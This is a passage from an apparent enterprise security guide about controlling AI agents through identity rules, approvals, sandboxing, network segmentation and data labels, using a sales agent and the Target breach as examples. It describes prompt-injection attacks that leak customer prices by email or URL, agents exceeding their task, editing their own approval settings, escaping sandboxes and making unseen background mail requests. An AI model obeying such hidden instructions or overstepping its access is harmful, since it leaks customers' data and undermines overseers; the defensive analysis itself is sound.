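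Suppose a salesperson opens the customer database at 9 a.m. to look up Harlow. The database sends the browser to Entra, which finds that two of the company's rules apply. One requires a compliant laptop, and Intune has marked the salesperson's laptop compliant. The other requires multifactor login, meaning a password plus a second proof of identity. The salesperson has not given a second proof today, so Entra asks for a fingerprint. Entra then issues an access token. The database checks the token and uses its contents to decide which records to show.

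In NIST's terms, Entra is the engine and the administrator, and the database is the enforcement point. Entra makes a new decision whenever it issues or refreshes a token, usually after about an hour. Some services can also end a session almost immediately after certain events, such as an administrator disabling the account. Otherwise the database relies on the 9 a.m. decision until the token expires. To follow Google's principle that a system should authorize every request, the database therefore has to check each one itself.

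An hour-old decision is tolerable for a salesperson who opens 15 records in that time. An agent might open thousands.

### The same request from the sales agent

Harlow emails the northern mailbox at 2 a.m. The sales agent needs Harlow's record to reply, so its harness requests a token for the customer database. *Conditional Access for Agent Identities in Microsoft Entra* (Farooque, 2026) summarizes the decision in four steps. Entra identifies the agent, finds the rules that cover it, checks its risk level if a rule refers to one, and issues or withholds the token.

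An agent's request lacks most of the evidence available in the 9 a.m. request. In January 2026, Farooque, who works at Microsoft, listed the controls that agents could not use, including multifactor login, device compliance, location and session length limits. Microsoft's *Design Conditional Access Posture for Agents*, from the first half of 2026, named agent risk as the only condition a rule could test and blocking as the only control it could apply. The stated reason was that agents have no interactive sessions. No person is present to use a fingerprint reader, and an agent that runs as a cloud service may have no device to inspect.

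Under the company's point system, the northern agent could earn the 20 points for past behavior and few others. It would never reach 80 if the company counted the missing evidence as zero. The company could instead drop the missing categories and rescale the total, but then past behavior alone would decide every request. Microsoft's rules for agent identities resemble this second option.

Entra's only control for the agent is to block it, which is as limiting as having only one condition. When a salesperson's sign-in looks odd, Entra can ask for more proof of identity, which most honest users supply within seconds. With the agent, the company must decide in advance whether, if the northern agent's risk level rises to medium overnight, to leave customers unanswered or let a possibly compromised agent keep answering them. Microsoft's example policy blocks only at high risk, but Microsoft notes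 that other organizations may want a different level.

In 2020, Rose and colleagues warned that a software agent might face weaker authentication requirements than a person, such as an API key instead of multifactor login, and that an attacker could get it to do something the attacker wasn't authorized to do. They were writing about programs that administer security systems, but the warning also applies to a sales agent that reads email from strangers.

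### Building an approved list out of blocks

A company that can only block agents can still choose which ones to let through. The administrator writes a rule that blocks every agent from every resource, then exempts agents with a particular label, which Microsoft calls a custom security attribute. If the northern agent has the label "approved" and an agent that somebody built last week has none, Entra refuses the new agent a token even if nobody has noticed that it exists. By contrast, Intune's list of forbidden applications allows any application that isn't on it.

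A company can also label resources, so it could let agents labeled "sales" reach the customer database but not the finance system. A rule that names the regional agents' blueprint also covers any agent the company later creates from that blueprint. Microsoft recommends running such rules in report-only mode first and provides ready-made policies that block high-risk agents.

Conditional Access rules apply only where Entra issues the token. If a developer connects the northern agent to a stock-checking service with an API key, the agent never requests a token from Entra, so Conditional Access doesn't evaluate its requests to that service. An administrator who sees a complete set of rules in Entra could easily miss that connection.

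### What changed later in 2026

The clearest change affects agents that have their own user accounts. By June, according to Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies*, a company could apply rules to these accounts based on the agent's device, operating system, network and risk. Entra could also require a compliant device instead of blocking access outright. These features were all in preview.

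To meet that requirement, the agent must run on a computer managed by Intune, such as one of the cloud computers in Windows 365 for Agents. An agent that runs directly as a cloud service would fail the requirement, with no way to fix the problem. Microsoft therefore added a condition that limits a rule to sessions started from a managed computer or another endpoint.

Suppose the northern agent always works on a cloud computer, and a thief uses its credentials from an ordinary server. If the device rule covers only sessions from endpoints, it may not apply to the thief's session. For an agent that should never run outside its cloud computer, the company would do better to require a compliant device for all the agent's sessions, which would block the thief's session.

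Agent identities had gained nothing comparable by June. Agent risk was still their only condition, and blocking was their only control. In September, Microsoft still instructed administrators using its China cloud to choose "Block". On November 17, Microsoft released a preview of a continuously updated agent risk level, which could shorten the time between an attack and a refusal. On the same day, Microsoft (2026) introduced policy plans, also in preview, which let an administrator define once who and what a set of rules covers instead of repeating it in each rule. Some of the templates are for agents.

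Less repetition would help, because the northern agent may already need two sets of rules. It opens the customer database under its agent identity and the mailbox under its user account, and a rule for one does not cover the other. A rule that names the blueprint covers only the agent identities, and a rule for "all users" does not cover the agent's user account. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, rules assigned to users don't apply to agents' user accounts, even when the rules name a group or a role.

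### When the agent works for the manager

Delegated access is harder to cover. Suppose the northern region's manager uses a second agent to prepare for a meeting with Harlow. The manager signs in to the agent's application, which uses token exchange to get a token for the customer database. The token includes a reference to the agent, but its subject is the manager, meaning that Entra is granting access to the manager's identity.

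Entra chooses its rules by subject, so it applies the manager's rules to the exchange, and a rule that blocks high-risk agent identities has no effect. *Conditional Access*, another log of documentation changes, records that Microsoft clarified this point in the second half of 2026, which suggests that administrators had been getting it wrong.

| How the agent gets access | Subject of the token | What a rule can test | What a rule can do |
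|---|---|---|---|
| Its own agent identity | The agent identity | Agent risk | Block |
| Its own user account | The agent's user account | Agent risk, and in preview its device and network | Block, or require a compliant device |
| Delegated access | The manager | The manager's sign-in, device, location and risk | Block, or require multifactor login or a compliant device |

Delegated access has the most checks, but they all apply to the manager. A company can require multifactor login before the manager lets the agent read anything. This stops a thief who has only the manager's password, but it doesn't prevent an email from misdirecting the agent an hour later.

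If the security team becomes suspicious, the obvious rule locks out the manager along with the agent. Anyone investigating Harlow's record also has to search two places, because lookups made with delegated access appear among users' non-interactive sign-ins, while those made by an agent identity appear among the sign-ins of programs.

In the spring, Microsoft announced that it was extending user policies to agents that work on a user's behalf, with decisions based on risk signals and custom security attributes. In November, it described controls for local agents that restrict a risky agent "while preserving the employee's own access". A company that relies on these controls should test them with its own delegated agent, because a rule that selects only agent identities will appear active in Entra but miss the delegated agent's traffic.

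### The invoice agent and the limits of a yes

These rules determine whether an agent gets a token for a system, but they don't control what the agent does inside it. When OpenAI's invoice agent tries to renew the document-signing subscription, the vendor and the amount are within its limits, so the payment system would accept the payment even though nobody authorized the agent to sign a contract.

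OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring an approval step that the agent cannot bypass before making any new commitment. The agent could process ordinary invoices on its own, but a person would have to approve the renewal.

The payment system has to be able to tell an invoice from a renewal, though, and it can't if it receives only a vendor and an amount. The company could require every payment to include the number of an invoice that someone has already approved. The agent has no such number for the renewal, so the payment fails even if the agent believes the renewal would be useful. This old accounting control works here because it does not depend on the agent's reasoning.

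OpenAI advises placing checks as close as possible to the effect they limit. In its example, a software project contains hidden instructions for a coding agent to install an unapproved component and turn off a security test. The project's rules block both changes. The agent can propose a fix, and may waste time on a bad one, but it isn't authorized to merge it into the finished software.

A database that offers only "read" and "write" permissions cannot make such a check alone. NIST points to AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation specification that gives applications a standard way to request a decision from an outside policy engine. The customer database could use it to check with the company's policy engine whether the northern agent may read Harlow's record for this particular email, but only after the database's vendor builds in support.

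For the sales agent, the easiest limits to enforce involve structured data. A quoting system can refuse any quote with more than 5% off, but it can't stop the agent from making a commitment by writing "we can do 20%" in an email. The company could require the agent to send prices only in documents from the quoting system, and have the mail server hold any message that mentions a price outside those documents. Some offers would still get through, since a phrase like "a fifth off" contains no figure.

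### Permission that runs out

A company can also limit how long an agent holds a permission. Privileged Identity Management, another part of Entra, already does this for employees. For example, an administrator who is eligible for a powerful role might have to activate it and then hold it for perhaps two hours. In November, Microsoft extended this to AI agents in preview. In December, Microsoft (2026) listed a preview of time-limited access to roles inside individual applications, which could suit a customer database better than a company-wide role.

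Suppose the northern agent merges duplicate customer records once a quarter. If it has permanent permission to edit, a hostile email could make it alter records on any night of the year. Limiting the permission to two hours each quarter means the email has to arrive during those two hours, out of about 2,190 in the quarter. But while the grant lasts, the agent can edit any record the role covers.

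A time-limited role also protects more if a person or a fixed schedule activates it, rather than the agent. If the agent can activate the role whenever it judges that it needs to, a hidden instruction can include activation as its first step.

A task-limited grant, such as a token for answering only Harlow's email, limits what an agent can do as well as how long it has access. When a legitimate task needs more access than its grant allows, OpenAI advises pausing to ask for a new decision instead of quietly widening access. It also prefers temporary grants to permanent ones in such cases, and advises reviewing the task again after each approved exception.

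The drawback of these grants is that somebody must describe the task in advance. That is easy for a quote but hard for "help Harlow sort out last year's orders", which might involve old contracts, the warehouse and the finance team. If the grants are too narrow, the agent will keep stopping, and someone will have to answer it each time.

### Approval as the agent's second login

For AI agents, human approval can take the place of multifactor login. A company may let a salesperson browse records after an ordinary sign-in but require a new fingerprint scan before they change a customer's bank details, which is called step-up login. When an AI sales agent tries to make the same change, the company can send the request to a manager's phone for approval.

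The person holding the phone can always answer a login prompt, because they know whether they are signing in right now. For an approval prompt, a manager has to judge whether somebody else's decision is right. To do that properly, the manager may have to read the email thread and check the contract.

People sometimes wrongly approve access requests even when they only have to decide whether they are the one signing in. In 2022 an attacker with an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to sign in, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. The contractor refused at first but eventually accepted one. Uber thought malware on the contractor's personal device had probably exposed the password. Microsoft reported the same month that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. At that rate, an attacker who had the passwords of all 1,000 people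 in a company would get into about ten accounts on the first try.

NIST compares these attacks to the approval fatigue that "overly chatty agents" cause. Number matching partly fixes the problem for logins. The sign-in page displays a number that the user has to type into their phone, and the contractor could not have done this without seeing the attacker's screen. The fix doesn't work well for agents, because a misdirected sales agent sends its request through the same channel as one working as intended. The manager would see the right number and could type it without reading anything else.

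Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission prompts. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve most of it too, so that figure alone does not show carelessness. The share of harmful requests that people refuse would be more useful, but measuring it requires planting harmful requests among the real ones.

An earlier Anthropic study found that people often stop reviewing each action individually. New users let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That can work for a programmer at a screen, but not for an agent handling a sales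 mailbox overnight when nobody is watching.

If the sales agent drafts 200 replies a day and the manager spends 30 seconds on each, reviewing them takes an hour and 40 minutes. If one draft in 1,000 is harmful, the manager will see one about every five days, and approving every draft unread would be the right decision 99.9% of the time. A manager is unlikely to still be reading the drafts closely after a month.

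### Asking less often

One remedy is for a person to approve a set of actions in advance, an approach NIST mentions under the name "flight plans". After a trade fair, the northern agent might propose to answer 80 new inquiries with the standard price list and leave anything from an existing customer for the manager. The manager reads one page instead of 80 drafts. The harness has to hold the agent to the plan, because a hostile email among the 80 could otherwise make it take other actions. The approach suits a batch of similar work better than an ordinary mailbox, where the manager would have to approve replies before the emails arrived.

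Organizations can also save approval prompts for actions with serious consequences. OpenAI includes changes to live systems, movements of sensitive data and significant financial or external actions. It also wants the prompt to describe the effect, the resource and the destination. For example, "Send Harlow's contract history to an address that first wrote to us three hours ago" gives the manager a reason to stop that "Allow the agent to use email?" leaves out.

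It is hard to decide which of the sales agent's actions count as serious. OpenAI's checklist for security chiefs includes contacting customers among the actions that need an independent check, and that is the agent's whole job. However, the check can be automated. The company could use a fixed rule to approve any reply that goes to the address in the customer's record and quotes list prices, and send the manager only replies with discounts, new addresses or attachments. If that leaves ten prompts a day instead of 200, the manager has time to read them. Prompts that arrive at night can wait until morning, and the agent can tell the customer that an answer is coming.

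Approving the reply also comes too late to prevent some harms. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarizes customer records and drafts responses. A person who approves each message controls what the agent sends by email, but the agent has already read the records and might disclose them through another tool.

A second model can take over some of the reviewing. Anthropic built such a reviewer for Claude Code and tested it in early 2026 on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user asked, as the invoice agent did. It missed 17% of them and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. That may well be better than a tired manager would do. OpenAI still would not rely on a model's judgment alone to prevent something that must never happen automatically, and a miss rate of about one in six supports that position. The reviewer can separate routine replies from doubtful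 ones, while the quoting system enforces the 5% limit on discounts.

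## Dividing networks and limiting what an agent can reach

A policy engine will sometimes grant access to the wrong requester, such as a thief with a valid token or an agent misdirected by a malicious email. Segmentation limits the damage by restricting what that requester can reach next. It works well against an intruder who moves from one machine to another, but less well against leaks through a sales agent, because that agent needs both the customer database and outgoing mail to do its job.

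### From guest networks to rules for single applications

Guest Wi-Fi is the most familiar kind of network segmentation. A visitor's phone can reach the internet through the office's equipment, but a firewall drops any traffic from the phone to the company's printers and servers. Many companies also set up separate networks for departments or for types of equipment, such as security cameras, and write firewall rules that specify which traffic may pass between them.

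Microsegmentation narrows these rules to a single application. For example, the customer database might accept connections only from the server that runs the sales application and refuse all other machines, even those in the same rack.

The first machine an intruder gets into rarely holds what the intruder wants, so the intruder tries to reach others, which security staff call lateral movement. In an undivided network of 100 computers, each can try to connect to 99 others, which makes 9,900 possible connections. If the company divides them into ten groups of ten, only 900 remain. A real company has to allow some traffic between groups, and an intruder will look for those openings. But there are fewer of them to watch, and the company can require a fresh sign-in at each.

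### The Target breach

In late 2013, thieves stole payment card data from the US retailer Target. The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2017) puts the loss at more than 41 million card accounts and the contact details of more than 60 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which counts financial and personal information together, gives a total of up to 110 million customers. The thieves moved the data to a server in Eastern Europe.

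State investigators found that the attackers had reached a Target gateway server with credentials stolen from a vendor, according to Fortune's *Target Pays Millions to Settle State Data Breach Lawsuits* (2017). Reporting on the breach identified the vendor as Fazio Mechanical, a small heating and cooling contractor. People close to the investigation told KrebsOnSecurity (2014) that the attackers put card-stealing software on a small number of cash registers and tested it between November 15 and 28. By November 30, they had spread it much more widely.

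Days after the breach became public, Target hired consultants from Verizon to test its network. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) obtained their confidential report. The consultants found "no controls limiting their access to any system", including the checkout registers. In one test they hacked a deli scale and used it to communicate with registers in a different store.

The consultants' tests are good evidence of how open the network was, but they don't show which route the attackers took. KrebsOnSecurity presents the findings as support for a working theory that the attackers came in through Fazio.

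Separation would not have protected the contractor's password, but neither a heating contractor nor a deli scale has any reason to connect to a cash register. If the registers had accepted connections only from the servers that manage them, the attackers would also have had to break into one of those servers. They might have managed it, since they had at least two weeks inside the network, but Target would have had another chance to notice them. Blocking outgoing connections from the card systems to unknown servers could also have made the data harder to remove.

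Target settled with 47 states and the District of Columbia for $18.5 million in 2017. The settlement also required the company to separate the systems that hold card data from the rest of its network.

### Why segmentation projects stall

Although Target was one of the largest retailers in the United States, its internal network was open enough that a scale could connect to a cash register. Other organizations have also been slow to divide their networks. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, Rose and colleagues wrote that a large organization was unlikely to move to zero trust in a single round of replacing its technology. They expected old and new designs to coexist, perhaps indefinitely.

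The hardest part is often finding out which connections the business needs. Suppose a company decides that only the sales application may connect to the customer database. Nobody remembers that a program on a finance server also connects once a quarter to calculate commissions. Two months later, the rule blocks that program and the salespeople are paid late.

To avoid this, a company can record its traffic for several months before it blocks anything, then have someone confirm what each connection is for. Fifty applications have 2,450 possible connections between them. Most never carry traffic, but each of the rest needs an owner who understands it, and some of those owners have left the company.

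Incentives also work against segmentation, because people notice when a rule stops commission payments but not when it keeps an intruder out of the database. After a rule causes an outage, a manager may ask for a broad exception to prevent another. Enough of these exceptions can reconnect the segments, even though the company's network diagram still shows them as separate.

Agents make this harder because their traffic is less regular. The commission program makes the same connection every quarter, so a long enough recording will include it, but the sales agent might not need the contract archive until a customer asks about an old warranty.

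### Sandboxes, destination lists and tool gateways

A sandbox is a restricted environment for running a program. The operating system, or other software outside the sandbox, decides which files the program can open, which other programs it can start and where it can connect. OpenAI points out that a harness does not by itself provide a sandbox. The harness may ask for approval before a risky step, but if it runs with an employee's full permissions, anything that gets around the approval request has those permissions too.

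The limits have to be outside the agent's control. Microsoft assumes that an agent will eventually do the wrong thing, either because of a poisoned log entry or on its own. An approval setting stored in a file that the agent can edit gives little protection, because the agent could turn it off with one tool call.

The sales agent's sandbox might let it read the folder with the price list, write to one temporary folder and start the program that opens attachments. If a hostile attachment takes over that program, the program still can't read the payroll files on the same server or install anything that remains after the task ends.

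A second limit covers the network. The company blocks direct connections from the sandbox and sends all of the sandbox's traffic through a proxy, a program that allows connections only to approved destinations. For the sales agent, these are the customer database, the mail server and the model provider. OpenAI warns that an agent can bypass higher-level controls if it has unrestricted outgoing connections and a shell, a program that runs typed commands. For example, an agent that is barred from sending attachments could use a command to upload the same file to a website.

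A destination list limits where an agent can send data, but not which data it sends. The model provider has to be on the list, and it receives every customer record that the harness includes in a prompt. The mail server is also on the list, and it will deliver to any address.

Tool gateways set finer limits, on the individual functions an agent can call. A connector to a mail service might offer functions to search, read, send and delete messages and to create forwarding rules. A gateway between the harness and the connector can show the agent only "read" and "send", and refuse calls to the others. OpenAI recommends treating each new tool as a grant of power and recording its owner, its expected effect and the agents allowed to use it. The gateway then stops an agent from using a tool it has found but isn't allowed to use. This works only if the agent has no other way to reach the mail service,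 so a gateway must be combined with the network limit.

To compare agents, OpenAI distinguishes an agent's reachable surface, which is everything it can read, change or contact, from its effective blast radius, which is the harm still possible after the organization's controls are applied. The stolen vendor login at Target shows why the blast radius matters more. The login was probably meant for a few routine tasks, but nothing stopped further movement through the network, so its blast radius included every cash register.

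A company can measure how much damage an agent could do only by trying to get past its own controls. OpenAI advises testing both normal use and plausible bypasses. In July 2026, OpenAI's own supposedly isolated test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is strong evidence that a company should test its isolation before relying on it.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

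Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) apply these limits to agents on employees' computers. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview in June. A developer lists the files and network destinations a task needs, and Windows enforces the list while the task runs.

Microsoft's October release post, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent needs to edit the site's files and may need to read the production server's settings. It might change those settings to finish faster, and break the live site. If its container allows it only to read the settings, any attempt to change them fails, whether it comes from the model or from code the model has written.

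Developers can choose the kind of container. Process isolation restricts one program, such as code the model just wrote, while it runs in the employee's own environment. It is fast enough for a programmer waiting for results. Session isolation gives the agent a separate Windows account and keeps it away from the employee's desktop, clipboard and keyboard. Because the account is separate, the logs can also show whether the agent or the employee opened a file.

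In June, Microsoft also listed micro-VMs among its plans. These are small virtual machines with a stronger, hardware-backed boundary, meant for agents that process sensitive data or run untrusted code. Microsoft mentioned research showing that language models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes.

Intune lets the company limit what developers can request. Suppose an employee in the northern sales office uses Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, to update price spreadsheets. In the agent containment settings, an administrator makes the price folder read-write and the contracts folder read-only, denies access to a folder of saved credentials and turns off external connections. The agent then requests a container from Windows that can edit both prices and contracts. Windows checks the request against the limits and refuses it because the contracts folder is read-only. According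 to Microsoft, the agent receives enough information to adjust its request, so it can try again with read-only access to the contracts.

Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported that MXC became generally available on Windows 11 in October. The Intune policies are less widely available. On November 17, Microsoft wrote that Intune "is rolling out" the policies for supported agents, while Burgerhout listed the process container controls as a preview. Three days later, Nair (2026), in *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access*, called the Intune policy a private preview, which would make it unavailable to most companies. An administrator should check whether the setting is available before planning around it.

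Burgerhout describes a learning and permissive mode as generally available. A company can use it to see what an agent does before enforcing limits, much as a segmentation team records traffic before writing firewall rules.

The first Intune policies cover Codex CLI and GitHub Copilot CLI. More agents work with MXC itself, including OpenClaw, and Millward lists Claude Code among those expected to follow.

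InfoQ (2026) reported that during the preview, Microsoft warned developers in its documentation not to treat MXC profiles as security boundaries yet, and commentators pointed to policies that allowed too much. The warning may no longer apply to the later October release, but it is a good reason to test the product.

The company also has to know whether the container holds the whole agent or only the code that the model writes. If the harness stays outside, it may still be able to call a mail tool with the employee's permissions, even though the generated code has no network access.

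A policy for employees' laptops would not cover a sales agent that runs in a data center. The company could move the agent to Windows 365 for Agents, which Microsoft described in June as generally available. Microsoft says that if an attacker takes over the agent's cloud computer, the impact stays within a machine that the company can discard. But the agent also signs in to the customer database and the mailbox, and discarding the machine does not recover a message the agent has already sent.

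### How the sales agent joins what the company has separated

Suppose the northern sales agent runs in a well-tested sandbox and can reach only the customer database, the mail server and the model provider. A competitor of Harlow's writes to ask what similar customers pay. The agent opens Harlow's record and replies with the price Harlow pays.

The database and the mail server each accepted a connection from an approved agent. The company has a rule for each connection, but no rule covers the agent taking information from Harlow's record and emailing it to a competitor, because the two systems never connect directly. The intruders at Target had to find a path from a contractor's login to the registers, whereas the company itself gave the sales department's agent a path from the database to email, because the agent would be of little use without one.

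The same record can leave by several paths, depending on the agent's tools:

| Path from the customer record | Permissions it needs | Does a destination list stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Record → agent → reply to the sender | Read records, send mail | No, the mail server is approved |
| Record → agent → saved note → later reply to another customer | Read records, save notes, send mail | No |
| Record → agent → query to a supplier's stock service | Read records, query the supplier | Only if the supplier is not on the list |
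| Record → agent → web address that contains the price | Read records, open web pages | Yes, unless the site is on the list |

The last path uses a web request instead of email. In a hidden instruction, the attacker tells the agent to open a page on the attacker's website, with Harlow's price added to the end of the address. The attacker then reads the price in the website's log of visits.

Employees could also use agents to get around device rules. Nair describes an employee whose laptop has failed its compliance check, so Conditional Access blocks the inbox. The employee might instead ask an agent for the information, and the agent could retrieve it through its own access.

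An agent that can both read sensitive data and send it outside, the pairing OpenAI warns about, can leak that data by accident. An attacker also needs a way to get instructions to the agent. In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison named the combination of private data, untrusted input and outside communication the "lethal trifecta". The sales agent has all three, and its untrusted input comes through a mailbox that anyone can write to.

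Removing any one of them stops an outsider from using the agent to extract a record, but each removal takes away a different part of the job:

| What the company removes | How the agent then works | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | It answers from the public price list | Customers' own prices, order history and contract terms |
| Untrusted input | It acts only on requests that salespeople write themselves | Answers to customers at night |
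| Sending | It writes drafts, and a salesperson sends them | Speed, and the time needed to read each draft |

The second option still allows accidents, because the agent keeps both the records and the ability to send. The third runs into approval fatigue.

The shared mailbox makes the first option harder than it looks, because it contains other customers' orders and complaints as well as the latest email from a stranger. An agent that can search the mailbox therefore gets private data and untrusted input from the same source. Even without the customer database, it could find Harlow's last order in an old thread and quote it to a competitor. To prevent this, the company would have to remove the agent's search tool and give it one message at a time.

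### Splitting the work between two agents

The company can keep more of the agent's usefulness by splitting its permissions between two agents. A reading agent handles the strangers' emails, and a quoting agent handles the customer records.

When an email arrives, an ordinary program passes it to the reading agent, which cannot access the database or the rest of the mailbox, or send anything. The reading agent fills in a form with product codes, quantities and a delivery date. The program checks that each code exists and each quantity is a number, then finds the customer from the sender's address. The quoting agent receives the completed form but not the email. It looks up that customer's prices and prepares a quote, and the program sends the quote to the address in the customer's record.

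Suppose Harlow's competitor hides an instruction in an email to send every customer's prices. The reading agent may try to obey, but it has no prices to send, and the form has no field in which to pass the instruction on. The worst it can do is enter the wrong product or quantity. If the competitor forges Harlow's address to get Harlow's prices, the quote goes to the real Harlow instead of the competitor. An attacker who has taken over Harlow's mailbox would still receive it.

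The split depends on the form. If the reading agent could pass along a summary in its own words, the summary might repeat the hidden instruction, and the quoting agent would then have both private data and untrusted input. The same could happen through the database if salespeople paste customers' emails into its notes field. The quoting agent should therefore be able to read the price and product fields but not the notes.

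This design gives up much of what made an agent attractive. A request for "last spring's terms if we take delivery before the trade fair" does not fit the form. The company also has to register, credential and maintain a second agent. For simple orders, it might replace the quoting agent with a conventional program, since looking up a price for a known customer and product requires little judgment.

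If 70 of every 100 emails fit the form, the two agents can answer those overnight. The other 30 go to the salespeople. A third agent could help them by reading both the email and the customer's record and drafting a reply, provided it cannot send anything and a salesperson checks the draft before it goes out.

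## Protecting email and company data

A salesperson whose laptop and login pass every check can still paste Harlow's contract into a private chat, so companies also protect the data itself. They control which apps can open it, where people can save it and whether they can copy it. Most of these controls are designed for data that leaves in its original form, but the AI sales agent can read the contract and reveal its terms in a new sentence.

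### Company data on a personal phone

On Android phones, a company can separate work data from personal data with a work profile, a container maintained by the operating system. The profile has its own storage and its own copies of apps, so a regional manager might have one copy of a calendar app for work and another for personal use. The company manages only the work copies. A chat app on the personal side can't open a customer list stored in the profile, and the company can erase the profile without deleting the manager's personal photos. But the manager can still read a price in the work profile and type it into a personal message.

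When employees won't let their employer manage any part of their phone, the company can rely on managed applications, which enforce its rules within the app. Microsoft offers such rules for iPhones, iPads and Android devices, whether or not the owner has enrolled the device. A work email app can require a PIN, block users from pasting its text into a personal app and prevent them from saving attachments to personal storage.

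The rules work only in apps whose developers have built in support for them. Some AI apps now support them, so the company could let the manager use one on a personal phone and still limit copying from it. The rules do not control what happens to a prompt on the AI provider's computers after the manager submits it.

A sensitivity label is a tag, such as "Confidential", that stays with a file or email when it moves. The company can also set the label to encrypt the file and control what each reader can do with it. For example, according to Microsoft, recipients of a "Do Not Forward" email can read it but can't forward it, print it or copy its text. The encryption stays with the file, so a stranger who finds a copy on a lost phone can't open it. An authorized reader can still photograph the screen.

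Data loss prevention (DLP) rules check what people send, upload or save. One rule might hold any outgoing email that contains a payment card number, and another might block uploads of files labeled "Confidential". These rules catch many accidents, such as attaching the wrong spreadsheet, but they detect only the labels and patterns that someone has specified.

### How a mailbox agent avoids the phone's controls

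Suppose the northern manager's phone has a work profile and a managed email app, and the sales agent reads the same mailbox from a data center. The mail service delivers messages directly to the agent's harness. The agent's copy never enters the work profile, so the PIN and the limit on pasting don't apply to the agent.

A personal cloud agent takes the same route once the manager connects it. Heaton (2026), a technology adviser, points out in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* that Entra's default setting lets employees approve an app's access to their own mailboxes. Heaton also describes research by NewCore, which sells controls for AI agents. NewCore gave its staff Grok Bot, an assistant from SpaceXAI. Over five days, two of the bots made 31 requests to email, calendars and other services while nobody was talking to them, sometimes with the laptop shut.

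The requests continued even though one employee had refused a morning check-in four times. None of them appeared in the bot's chat history. Grok Bot's maker called this a built-in feature and on November 12 added a setting that lets administrators turn it off. All 31 requests were read-only, and NewCore's product held each one for an approval that nobody gave. Without that product, the employees' phones would have shown no sign that anything was reading their mail.

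### Six powers over a mailbox

"Access to email" combines several powers, and the sales agent does not need all of them.

| Power | Use to the sales agent | Main danger | Should the agent have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Finding a customer's earlier messages | It brings other customers' orders into a reply | No |
| Read | Understanding the request | The message contains hidden instructions | Yes, one conversation at a time |
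| Draft | Preparing replies for a salesperson | The salesperson sends a wrong draft unread | Yes |
| Send | Answering routine requests at night | It leaks data or promises a discount | Only to the address in the customer's record |
| Delete | Clearing out spam | It destroys orders and complaints | No |
| Change forwarding rules | None | Every later message goes to an outsider | No |

The agent therefore needs to read, draft and, within limits, send email. If the company splits the work between two agents, the program between them can send the email. A single agent that both reads and sends can leak a record, so the limit on recipients matters more than any other entry in the table.

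Forwarding rules deserve particular care because they keep running after the company shuts the agent down. If an attacker uses an email to trick the agent into creating one, the mail service will continue copying messages to the attacker. The sales agent also doesn't need permission to delete email, since it can move spam to a folder that a salesperson empties once a week.

Microsoft's and Gmail's mail permissions both combine drafting with another power. In Microsoft's API, the permission to create drafts also lets a program delete messages, while sending requires a separate permission. In Gmail, the permission to write drafts also lets a program send them. A company that wants an agent only to write drafts therefore has to grant the extra power and use a tool gateway to block the unwanted calls. Both services put forwarding rules under a separate settings permission, which an administrator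 can withhold.

An agent that can only read and summarize can also cause harm. Heaton cites research by the security firm Barracuda on phishing emails with hidden text aimed at AI assistants. In one example, the text instructed an assistant to include in its summary a false priority task to change a supplier's bank details. An employee who trusted the summary would then make the payment, so the assistant would not have to send or delete anything.

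### Why the label has to work before the agent reads

Suppose Harlow's contract gives Harlow 12% off list prices, and the contract's label lets the sales team view the file but not copy from it. A salesperson who opens the file finds the copy command turned off. They could retype the terms, but they have seen the label and know they shouldn't.

If the sales agent reads the contract, it might tell a competitor that "similar customers pay roughly an eighth less". That sentence contains no copied text, no label and no figure 12, so a DLP rule on outgoing mail has nothing to match. Once the contract is in the model's prompt, no later check can reliably tell which parts of a reply depend on it, so the mail or file service has to check whether the agent may have the text before handing it over.

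Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs, checks an old permission called EXTRACT, which also controls whether a person may copy text from an encrypted file. According to Microsoft, if an employee may view a file but lacks EXTRACT, Copilot can offer a link to the file but can't summarize it.

Copilot can still use an encrypted file if the user's permissions include EXTRACT. The default permission level for an encrypting label, "Editor", includes it. Microsoft notes that of Outlook's two ready-made options for email, "Do Not Forward" withholds EXTRACT and "Encrypt-Only" grants it. An administrator who chose "Encrypt-Only" to keep an email away from AI would therefore leave it open to Copilot for every recipient.

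A company can also write a DLP rule that tells Copilot to skip everything with a certain label, encrypted or not. Copilot may still list the item as a source, but it doesn't open the contents. Microsoft says the rule doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before January 1, 2025, and doesn't scan files that an employee uploads into a prompt. Changes to the rule can take four hours to reach Copilot. The rule originally covered only files in Microsoft's cloud storage, but Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* announced an extension to files in any location, including an employee's own disk, with a rollout planned from April 2026.

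When Copilot writes a new document from a confidential one, it also applies the confidential label to the new document, and if it can't apply the label, it doesn't add the text. This partly addresses the problem of restated content, because the label depends on the source rather than the wording. But Copilot Chat does not recognize labels on data it reaches through connectors to outside systems. If Harlow's price came from a customer database connected this way, Copilot would have no label to pass on.

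Another weakness is that these checks cover only the person asking, not everyone who will read the answer. Microsoft's Channel Agent answers questions in a Teams channel. It checks whether the employee who asked has the EXTRACT right, but not whether the other members do, so it may summarize a file that some of them can't open. Microsoft warns the employee about this. The sales agent's reader is a customer or a stranger. The agent can safely quote Harlow's contract to Harlow but not to anyone else, and file permissions set for employees can't express that difference.

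### Agents that do not check labels

Copilot follows these limits because Microsoft programmed it to. In an online session in February 2026, a customer asked whether a label could stop someone from uploading a document to ChatGPT or Gemini. A Microsoft employee replied that the label would not block the upload, but that the AI could not read the contents if the label included encryption. A separate DLP rule on the user's computer can block the upload.

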